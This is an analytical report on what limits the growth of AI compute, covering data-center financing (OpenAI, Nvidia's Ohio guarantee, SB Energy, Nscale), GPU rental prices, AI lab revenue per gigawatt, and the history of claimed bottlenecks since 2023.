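Patel gives no dates and names no supplier. OpenAI had just announced the $110 billion when he spoke in March 2026, so the four months probably ran from late 2025 to early 2026. Reports from that period suggest credit was tight. In early December, Nvidia's finance chief said Nvidia had still not signed its planned $100 billion deal with OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t* (2025). *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*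 (Stan, 2026) reported that debt for a data center CoreWeave was to use cost 10% in November 2025 and 7% in June 2026.

But "everyone" seems to be an exaggeration, since OpenAI (2026) announced a 1.2 GW lease with SB Energy on January 9, probably within the four months. This is a weak counterexample, because SB Energy's parent, SoftBank, is a large investor in OpenAI, and SoftBank and OpenAI put $1 billion into SB Energy as part of the same deal. Independent suppliers may well have refused.

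If Patel is right about the rest, the episode is unusually clear evidence that a lack of capital can limit one company. Suppliers that had turned OpenAI away changed their answer within weeks of the new funding, even though the money had not built a power line or a chip factory. The episode is much weaker evidence about the industry, because those suppliers could have leased the same capacity to someone else, although Patel said in March that few other buyers were looking for large amounts of extra compute.

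It also takes a year or more after a contract is signed for the compute to start running, so most of the growth to over 6 GW that Patel forecast for OpenAI in 2026 must have come from sites already under way. The four lost months would mainly affect capacity in 2027 and later.

The $110 billion did not permanently solve OpenAI's credit problem either. At $10–13 billion a year per gigawatt, it would pay for about 2 GW under a five-year contract. By August OpenAI wanted to lease four times that capacity for 20 years.

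### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

That lease is for the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy plans to build and own. OpenAI signed 17 leases covering about 8 GW, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that the first 800 MW should open by 2028. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW. It had first considered about $250 billion and then less than $120 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026).

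Accounts differ on what Nvidia would pay for. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes a guarantee of conditional lease and power payments. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes a residual value guarantee, a promise that the finished buildings will be worth a set amount. According to Nvidia's own *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the guarantee covers both defined portions of the lease and power payments and a specified residual value.

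The guarantee applies only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price. If it can't, it must try to sell the site, and Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, up to the cap. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise is worth little if OpenAI is insolvent.

A rough calculation suggests that this protection would give a lender who financed the buildings a good chance of getting its money back even if it lost the tenant. SB Energy expects $430 billion from data-center contracts covering 8.8 GW. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt a year, close to the $2.6 billion that CoreWeave will pay in Richmond. At SB Energy's rate, the rent on 4.25 GW would total about $208 billion over 20 years, and Nvidia's cap covers half of it. The buildings would cost only about $60 billion, at Epoch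 AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt.

Nvidia says that the largest cloud companies can secure sites on their own, while many AI labs are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". It has an interest in saying so, since it expects each generation of chips at the campus to bring in $150–200 billion and will be the only supplier for the part it guarantees. Its willingness to risk $105 billion is better evidence than its explanation, as is a clause in SB Energy's share prospectus. SiliconANGLE reported that the clause requires OpenAI to find another guarantor if Nvidia does not back the remaining 3.78 GW. OpenAI's own commitment to pay was evidently not enough, even after it had raised $110 billion.

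Critics call such deals circular because a chipmaker is helping its customer pay for a place to put its chips. Nvidia answers that OpenAI will pay the lease and that other tenants could use the site. That is true in ordinary times, but if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Nvidia would at the same time lose a major customer, face claims under the guarantee, and have trouble finding a new tenant.

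The guarantee also doesn't cover the construction period, when the project is most likely to go wrong. It takes effect in phases as data centers open between 2028 and 2030, so lenders who fund construction still bear the risk that the buildings or their power plant will be late.

### SB Energy and Nscale

SB Energy needs a large amount of outside capital. Of its 8.8 GW of contracted capacity, 0.8 GW is under construction and work has not started on the other 8 GW, according to Renaissance Capital. The company lost $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $138.7 million, Reuters reported. It hoped to raise $5–7 billion by selling shares, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). At $14 billion per gigawatt, the buildings for the remaining 8 GW would cost $112 billion, so the share sale would cover about 5%. Lenders would have to provide most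 of the rest, but they usually want shareholders to put in money that absorbs the first losses.

SB Energy planned to go public in September. Bu (卜), citing the New York Times, reports that its banks could not find enough buyers within the price range it wanted and that investors doubted a valuation of $50 billion or more (*全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*). By late October, SB Energy was considering waiting until December or the next year (The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*). Investors might still accept a lower price, though, and SoftBank could also put in more of its own money.

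Nscale, a London neocloud, has a similar gap between contracts and cash. It reported $103.4 billion of customer commitments at the end of August, but only about $2.6 billion was in active contracts. In the first half of 2026 it lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Its debt has reached $5.5 billion, and it told investors, "We will require additional capital to fund our business" (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*).

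Nscale's largest contract is with Anthropic, which agreed to rent capacity at a campus in West Virginia for six years, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). The contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, and Nscale plans to open the first 2 GW of the campus in 2028. In September nobody had made a binding commitment to finance the project. Nscale needs to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity for it, according to *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (东方财富网, 2026).

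Anthropic can end its deal with Nscale if Nscale misses its milestones or fails to supply compute reliably. Bryant quotes Nscale's filing as allowing "only limited relief in the event of supply-chain delays", after which Anthropic may be entitled to end the deal "without liability". This makes the money harder to raise, because lenders want a contract that will last as long as the loan. If they hesitate, Nscale falls behind schedule and Anthropic gains the right to end the deal.

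The contract would bring in an average of $7.4 billion a year, which leaves little room for expensive debt. If Nscale borrowed the whole $30 billion and repaid it over the six years, it would owe about $6.7 billion a year at 9.25% interest and $8.1 billion at 16%. The real terms should be easier, because the buildings will outlast the contract and shareholders will put up part of the money. But Nscale also has to pay for electricity and staff from that income.

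Nvidia, a shareholder in Nscale, also supports about $860 million of the company's lease obligations and contributed to its $3.1 billion funding round in September, according to Li. That round is only about a tenth of what the Anthropic project needs.

### The fall in November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data-center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

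A fall in share prices doesn't reduce the cash a company already has, but it means the company must sell more new shares to raise the same amount, about 14% more after a 12% fall. The rise in CoreWeave's bond yields was a stronger warning. *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that bonds the company had sold in June at 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October. A CoreWeave bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16% on November 6, according to CNBC, as cited in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026).

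| Date | Borrower | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Developer of a site for CoreWeave | 10% |
| June 2026 | Applied Digital, developer of a site for CoreWeave | 7% |
| June 2026 | CoreWeave itself | 9.675% |
| September 2026 | Blue Owl affiliate, site for CoreWeave | 9.25% |
| Mid-October 2026 | CoreWeave itself | About 15% |
| November 6, 2026 | CoreWeave itself | More than 16% |

The last two figures are what investors earn if they buy existing bonds at a discount. CoreWeave still pays the original interest, 9.625% on the 2032 bond, which trades at roughly 75–80 cents on the dollar at a 16% yield. The company pays the higher rate only when it borrows again. It had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. Refinancing all of it at a rate 6 percentage points higher would cost about $2.1 billion more a year, or a fifth of its annualized second-quarter revenue. Lenders with a claim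 on a particular site would probably charge less than buyers of CoreWeave's own bonds, but if they charged 16% too, a project like Richmond could not go ahead.

Lenders were mostly sorting strong companies from weak ones, not refusing risky borrowers in general. In mid-October, speculative-grade companies paid 8.41% on average, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That was an 18-month high, but little more than half of CoreWeave's yield. In November, the cost of insuring debt against default rose even for the strongest AI companies, though from a low level, and insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's.

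New companies found it harder to sell shares. Firmus, an Australian cloud company, withdrew its listing in October, according to 智通财经's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). On November 10, Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed a report that Nscale might delay its listing too. By early December, Nscale had postponed it until 2027, most likely until March. The delay leaves Nscale less time to raise $30 billion before the first 2 GW of its West Virginia campus are due, though it does not cancel the campus.

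Wheatley (2026) reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Microsoft dropped a data center project with Nscale in the United Kingdom in October, before the fall. In this case, losing the customer threatened the financing, rather than financing problems causing the loss of the customer.

### Capital as a derived limit

The main objection to treating capital as a separate limit is that lenders usually withdraw because of another problem. If they leave because the power is late, the underlying limit is power, and if they doubt that AI companies will earn enough to pay the rent, it is demand.

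Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus without gas or an air permit, fits this objection. Its $18 billion loan fell to 89–91 cents on the dollar because of those problems, according to Bu. The lenders have a paper loss of about $1.6–2 billion, but the project keeps the money it has already borrowed. Another billion dollars would not produce a permit, so the shadow price of capital there is close to zero. Once gas arrives, lenders should become more willing to lend without any fix to the capital market.

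Other companies also cite causes besides finance. Holtec, a nuclear company, said it shelved its plan to list its shares mainly because data-center development was uncertain. Reports attribute Nscale's delay to construction obstacles in the United Kingdom and Norway as well as investors' mood. In Ohio, a SoftBank affiliate is supposed to develop a 9.2 GW gas plant for SB Energy's campus, but Latitude Media found that nobody had yet financed, contracted or built it. New orders for the largest turbines arrive after 2030, so the data center might not open in 2028 even if it is fully financed itself.

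OpenAI's four months fit the objection less well. Suppliers worried that the company could not pay, and they came back when it had the cash, although the power supply had not changed. Doubt about OpenAI's future revenue caused the shortage of capital, but investors with a different view of that revenue ended the shortage by providing $110 billion, long before anyone could know what the revenue would be.

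A lack of finance can stop a project even when it results from another limit, because under the minimum rule a site that nobody will fund delivers nothing. The lack of finance can also continue after the original problem is solved. A builder that solves its permit problem in January may still have to wait until March to sell new shares, while its customer's deadline gets closer.

The same delay does much more damage to a financially weak builder. Six months without rent on a gigawatt costs the owner $5–6.5 billion. Google could absorb that, since it plans $180 billion of capital spending in 2026. Nscale earned $140.6 million in half a year and could also lose its largest customer. Inexperienced developers are behind almost half of the planned American capacity, so a shortage of capital could stop much of the announced capacity without much affecting what opens in 2026.

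A project can survive losing its first backer if a richer company takes it over. In April, OpenAI withdrew from Nscale's projects in Norway and the United Kingdom. Microsoft took over the Norwegian project, and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the British one, according to Li. In such cases the industry may lose only some time. Replacing OpenAI in Ohio would be much harder. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the full 8 GW campus and its chips would cost about $400 billion, more than half of what the 14 largest operators are spending in 2026.

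## Demand and uncertain revenue

An AI lab may hesitate to rent more data-center capacity even when it is turning customers away for lack of computers. Before construction starts, a developer usually wants the lab to commit to five years of rent, which comes to $50–65 billion per gigawatt. The lab may doubt that its revenue will still cover the rent in 2030.

### What an old chip rents for

The rental price of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is a good gauge of present demand because the chip is no faster than when it was new. An increase in the price can't be due to better performance, and the price should normally fall as better chips arrive. In Patel's example, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 in 2026, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips shipping by the million, and $0.70 in 2027, when the Rubin generation reaches the same volume. The example assumes that customers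 can get as many new chips as they want, and so wouldn't pay extra for the same work on an old one.

Rents did fall like this at first. In 2024, Latent Space's *$2 H100s* described a burst bubble in GPU rentals, with prices dropping by 40% or more a year. By its calculation, an owner renting out H100s would lose money at rents below $1.65 an hour and do worse than the stock market below $2.85.

The October 2025 figure and the first March figure in the table come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which also reported that on-demand rental capacity had sold out. The other March figure is Patel's, and the October 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

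| Date | Kind of price | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| March 2026 | Highest price Patel had seen for a two- to three-year contract | $2.40 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Actual transactions at neoclouds | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price, 36 listings | $3.53 |

These are different kinds of price, so the table shows the direction of the change better than its size. Even an average of one kind can mislead, because it rises when a cheap provider runs out of chips and takes down its listing, even if no seller has raised a price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contracts and is designed to resist such jumps.

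Still, an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour brings in almost twice the $1.40 an hour that Patel says it costs to deploy. With Epoch AI's allowance for servers and cooling, each H100 needs about 1.75 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of site power would run about 570,000 of them. Rented around the clock at that price, they would earn $13.7 billion a year, slightly more than the $10–13 billion that a gigawatt of newer chips earns under long contracts.

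Better software explains part of the rise. Patel points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 now produces more and better output than it did three years ago. Customers will pay more for that output as long as they can't get enough new chips.

Large, secure clusters of new chips cost even more. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. This is about $11 an hour per chip, about twice the open-market rate at the time. Google designs its own accelerators and builds its own data centers, so it probably would not pay a rival this much if it had enough compute.

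The newest evidence is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that only the B300 became cheaper to rent in the week to November 28, falling to $10.85 an hour. The B200 rose to $9.52, and the older H100 and H200 also rose.

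Servers may go unsold because buyers have no powered building to put them in, but then rents on machines already running should stay high. If rents fell across the whole market, that would mean either demand had weakened or supply had caught up. Some of the unsold servers may also have lost their intended customers when the US government moved in November against chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

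High rents show that compute is scarce, but not why, since a shortage of chips, buildings, electricity or capital would raise the price of an hour on an H100. How owners use their old chips is better evidence. If power were the main limit, owners could earn more by replacing H100s with newer chips that do more work per watt, while a chip shortage would lead them to keep the H100s running. New two- to three-year contracts for H100s fit a chip shortage somewhat better, although some owners may keep H100s only because their buildings can't cool newer racks.

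### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Whether customers will keep paying these rents depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, which Patel calls the biggest customers of the companies building data centers. Anthropic's figures come mostly from the prospectus for its November share sale, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from investors and leaked documents; *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) brings these together.

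| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth between the two quarters | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of $2.5 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | About $50 billion (end of September) | About $81 billion (end of October) |

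The two columns aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic's adjusted profit also leaves out stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the least reliable figure. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so an extra $100 million of usage in four weeks raises the run rate by $1.3 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion a year, but OpenAI later told investors that it had ended the month at about $50 billion.

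### Revenue per gigawatt

Holbrook and colleagues say a gigawatt can earn a lab $100 billion a year. That is about eight to ten times the rent, but the rent is what a tenant pays the owner for all the computers, however they are used. The $100 billion is what a lab could receive from its own customers for the computers that serve them, a task called inference.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview from later in 2026, Patel says that labs use only about 40% of their compute for inference and the rest for research and training. At $100 billion per gigawatt of inference, a lab would earn $40 billion per gigawatt of all its compute, or three to four times the rent. That revenue has to cover salaries and other costs as well as the rent.

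No lab seems to earn $100 billion per gigawatt yet. Patel says that Anthropic has reached as much as $50 billion and that the labs are heading toward $100 billion. For a rough check, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion at an annual rate, according to the prospectus. Patel estimates that the company started the year with less than 2 GW and will end it with more than 5 GW, so its third-quarter average was probably between 3 and 5 GW.

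| Anthropic's compute in the third quarter (assumed) | Yearly revenue per GW of all compute | Yearly revenue per GW of inference, at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | $23 billion | $57 billion |
| 4 GW | $17 billion | $42 billion |
| 5 GW | $14 billion | $34 billion |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's revenue is somewhat more than the rent on all its compute, which is consistent with its small adjusted profit. If OpenAI had 4 GW, its revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt of total compute, which at best just covers the rent. That fits its heavy losses, especially since many people use ChatGPT for free.

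Revenue per gigawatt can also change quickly. In March, Patel calculated that Anthropic would need another 4 GW of inference to add $60 billion of revenue, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Within months, he had raised his estimate to up to $50 billion per gigawatt. He attributes the increase to better models. He warns that revenue per gigawatt could stall or fall if safety concerns or regulation keep labs from releasing their best models, because cheaper competitors would catch up.

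Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, suggested one way to reach $100 billion. A gigawatt would produce that much value a year if it could run a million AI workers, each as useful as an office worker paid $100,000 a year. But he doesn't think AI can do all of an office worker's job yet.

If compute is worth so much more to a lab than it costs, competition should push up the rent. This has happened only in some cases. Patel's explanation is that most builders need a signed customer contract before they can borrow, which gives the customer the stronger bargaining position. Companies rich enough to build before they have a customer can charge far more. SpaceX gets $25–40 billion per gigawatt a year for finished compute, but Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 billion even at the end of 2027.

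### Anthropic's cautious buying

Anthropic had too little compute to serve its customers in early 2026, partly by choice. Patel says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed contracts for less compute than the company might have managed, because it could go bankrupt if revenue grew later than expected. OpenAI signed far larger contracts before it had the money to pay for them.

A lab that commits to 5 GW for five years at $10–13 billion per gigawatt per year would owe $50–65 billion a year, or $250–325 billion in total.

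| What happens to the revenue | Rent with no revenue to pay it |
|---|---|
| Half arrives on time, half a year late | $25–32.5 billion |
| All of it arrives a year late | $50–65 billion |
| None of it ever arrives, and the lab can't cancel | $250–325 billion |

A delay of one year also leaves only four years of revenue to cover five years of rent. To break even on the rent, the lab would have to earn $62.5–81 billion in each of those four years instead of $50–65 billion.

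At the start of 2026, a year's delay on this scale could have ruined Anthropic. SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, and even the $30 billion funding round the company announced shortly before Patel's March interview would not have covered the year's rent. Anthropic's caution limited contracted demand. Customers would have used more compute, but few builders would go ahead without a signed contract. It is less clear that the industry as a whole built less as a result, since OpenAI was signing contracts at the time and TSMC was already turning down Google's requests for more chips.

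This caution raised Anthropic's costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which the prospectus says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX may account for much of that spending. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the contract's price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a clause letting either side leave on 90 days' notice. The clause cuts Anthropic's exposure from as much as $45 billion to about $3.75 billion.

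At SpaceX's prices, a lab that buys late pays $12–30 billion more per gigawatt each year than it would under an ordinary long contract. A lab that signs a year too early loses $10–13 billion per gigawatt. Buying late can therefore cost more, but it is easier to survive because the lab already has paying customers to help cover the higher rent. A lab that signs too early owes the money before those customers arrive.

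Anthropic can now take on much more risk. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these would cover at least three years of rent in the example, even if Anthropic had no revenue.

Anthropic has also become much less cautious. Rijo reports that its commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, have reached $895.4 billion over about two decades. Much of that is probably due early, though spread evenly it would be about $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend,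 and might struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation.

### The skeptics' case

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, is among those who doubt that AI revenue can ever justify the spending. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, while the 14 largest data center operators are spending nearly $750 billion in 2026. Comparing these figures directly overstates the shortfall, because the spending pays for equipment that lasts for years, and much of it serves other customers or the operators' own products. Skeptics also raise more specific objections.

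Skeptics argue that too much depends on two unprofitable labs. Patel estimates that the two are taking about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. The labs' own customers are more varied. Over the past year, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier, and about 250 paid more than $10 million. Patel adds that anyone can rent a rack of new Nvidia chips, run a free Chinese model such as Kimi on it, and earn more than the rent. If so, other tenants could take over some of the labs' compute. But Ehsan warns that revenue from usage can fall as fast as it rose, and if both labs cut back at once, smaller companies could hardly fill the gap at the same price. The skeptics are right about concentration, and the risk is growing.

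Critics argue that suppliers create their own demand by funding their customers. Amazon has invested or promised up to $33 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio. Ehsan notes that some of Amazon's and Alphabet's investment comes back to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to tell how much of that demand would exist without the investment. The investments also raise the suppliers' reported profits when AI companies rise in value. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic.

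This objection is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Amazon's investment covers at most a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and Anthropic's customers already pay for nearly all its running costs. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, on the adjusted figures, so more than half of its spending had to come from investors or savings. Some of its demand for compute could disappear if investors stopped funding it, even if people used ChatGPT as much as before.

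The price of AI work is also falling. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. The usual argument is that cheaper AI increases use enough to raise total spending, which was narrowly true in November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers paid 39% less per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, and used 79% more tokens. Use had to grow by 64% to offset the lower price, and total spending rose by 8%.

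One month is weak evidence that the lower price caused the extra use. The average price falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company cuts its prices. Spending growth had also slowed from 40% in October. Anthropic's accounts support the reply more clearly. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

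A lab that cuts prices because its models need fewer chips for each answer can earn as much per gigawatt as before, but one that cuts prices only to keep up with a competitor earns less per gigawatt while paying the same rent. H100 rents rose through most of 2026 while AI prices fell, which suggests that better efficiency and heavier use more than made up for the price cuts over that period.

### Current deliveries and future commitments

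Demand probably did not limit how much compute companies brought into operation in 2026. Almost no finished data center space was vacant, an H100 rented for about twice what it cost to deploy, and Anthropic paid a premium for whatever compute it could get at short notice. The main reason for doubt is the unsold servers reported at the end of the year, but most rents had not yet fallen.

The labs can also roughly afford their current capacity. If each ends 2026 with 5 GW, their combined rent at ordinary rates will be $100–130 billion a year, and their latest annualized revenues total about $131 billion. That leaves little for salaries and other costs, so OpenAI in particular still depends on investors.

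The two labs will find it much harder to cover their bills next year. Patel expects the world to add about 50 GW in 2027. If the labs take 40–50% of it, they will have 30–35 GW in total and owe $300–455 billion a year. To cover that, their combined revenue would have to grow to 2.3–3.5 times its current level, or by 23–37% every quarter for a year. Both labs grew faster than that in the third quarter. But if spending on AI models kept growing at November's rate of 8% a month, it would rise by about 26% a quarter, near the bottom of that range. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

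Doubt about revenue limits future commitments more than current deliveries, and it limits some companies much more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have already signed for very large amounts of capacity, while a data-center developer without a strong customer may never start building. If the labs' revenue falls short, they will probably first give up the compute whose contracts are easiest to exit, such as Anthropic's capacity at SpaceX, and try to renegotiate the long contracts later.

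## How the binding constraint moved from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, suppliers, buyers and analysts have blamed the shortage of AI compute on chip packaging, data-center space, electricity, logic chips, memory and electrical equipment. Nearly all of them had a stake in the explanation they gave, because they were selling something or accounting for their own performance.

| When | Named limit | Who named it | Their interest |
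|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | Advanced packaging and HBM | SemiAnalysis; TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu | SemiAnalysis sells supply-chain data; TSMC wanted customers to wait rather than leave |
| February–April 2024 | Data-center space, transformers, electricity | SemiAnalysis; Elon Musk; Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg | Musk's company Tesla sells batteries and solar panels; Meta needs utilities and regulators to move faster |
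| November 2025 | Powered buildings | Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella | Late buildings worry investors less than weak demand |
| January–March 2026 | Logic chips and memory | TSMC's customers, as relayed by C.C. Wei; SemiAnalysis | The customers wanted TSMC to build more fabs |
| August–October 2026 | Powered buildings and electrical equipment | Musk; Morgan Stanley | Musk's SpaceX rents out finished compute; the bank recommends shares in power companies |

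A claim can be true even if whoever makes it stands to gain from it, so a better test is whether it agrees with delivery times, prices or stocks of idle equipment.

### 2023: packaging

By July 2023, Nvidia's H100 had sold out until early 2024. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) traced the shortage through the supply chain that month in *AI Capacity Constraints*. The GPU die was easy to get because weak sales of PCs, phones and ordinary servers had left the TSMC process used to make it running below 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered wafers early, for a slightly better price, and TSMC stored them nearly finished until there was enough packaging capacity to turn them into chips.

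Those idle wafers show that there was spare capacity for logic chips and that packaging or HBM was the constraint. A slump in phone demand could free logic capacity but not much packaging or HBM, since both already served mainly AI. Patel and colleagues called packaging the real bottleneck, although HBM was also scarce, and SK Hynix made over 95% of the type used in the H100.

In September, Liu said that TSMC could meet only about 80% of its customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*). He was blaming his own company's production line and giving customers a reason to try other packagers, which makes his statement more credible than a complaint about someone else's product. The other packagers were cautious because a mistake on an accelerator, unlike one on an ordinary processor, can ruin the memory mounted beside the chip as well as the chip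 itself.

OpenAI had delayed releasing models that handle images because it lacked GPUs, but some of the demand for GPUs was precautionary. Patel and colleagues described companies buying them for products that might have no market. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was reportedly ordering more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips before US export controls tightened further.

### 2024: shorter waits and warnings about power

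The wait for an H100 peaked at 8–11 months. By late February 2024 it was down to 3–4 months, and some companies that had bought large numbers of the chips were reselling them, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). The wait later fell to 8–12 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

Nvidia gave a different impression. One week before TrendForce's article, Robison (2024) reported in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* that Jensen Huang had to discuss how fairly the company chose who could buy. Both accounts can be accurate, since buyers still had to wait three months, but Nvidia's account alone didn't show how much the shortage had eased.

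The wait shortened about a year before Liu expected the packaging shortage to end. Increased packaging supply explains part of this, and the end of hoarding probably explains some of the rest. A customer who expects to wait 11 months orders extra, then cancels or resells when the wait shrinks. Packaging was still not plentiful in 2024, when Epoch AI listed it and HBM as the limits on chip production.

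Attention had already moved to buildings and power. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros argued in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (March 2024) that a lack of data-center capacity was holding back AI, especially training, because thousands of GPUs have to sit close together to exchange data quickly. Around the same time, Musk said at a conference that chips had been in short supply a year earlier, that electrical transformers would be next, and that by 2025 companies would not find enough electricity to run all their chips (IoT World Today's *Elon Musk on the Future of AI, Self-Driving Cars*).

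In April, Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. He said nobody had yet built a 1 GW data center, and that new power plants and transmission lines take many years. Meta had caused part of the problem itself. Data Center Dynamics notes that in late 2022 the company scrapped facilities already in development to redesign them for AI. Construction normally takes 18–24 months, so some of those buildings might otherwise have opened around the time of the interview.

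The clusters of 2024 were small by later standards. Meta was then training its largest Llama model on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI calculated that they needed 27 MW, based on 1,700 watts per GPU, including cooling and supporting equipment. That is about 2% of the IT power at Colossus 2 in late 2026.

National totals also suggest that electricity was not yet the limit. Nvidia was planning to ship more than 400,000 H100s a quarter:

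400,000 × 4 quarters × 1,700 watts = about 2.7 GW a year

SemiAnalysis expected North American data centers to add about 12 GW of IT capacity for all uses in 2024. There was probably enough room for the chips overall, but there were few sites where one company could put tens of thousands of them together. The warnings about electricity were mostly forecasts.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI published a much more detailed forecast of how large a single training run could be in 2030, and whether the computing used could keep growing about fourfold each year, as it was then. At that rate, a 2030 run would take 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably took. Epoch AI mostly left aside whether anyone would pay for such a run, so its forecast did not test capital as a limit.

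| Possible limit | Largest training run in 2030 (units of 10^29 operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1–5 GW | 0.1–3 |
| Power shared across several American sites, 2–45 GW | 0.2–20 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1–50 |
| Training data | 0.6–2,000 |
| Unavoidable delays within the computation | 30–1,000 |

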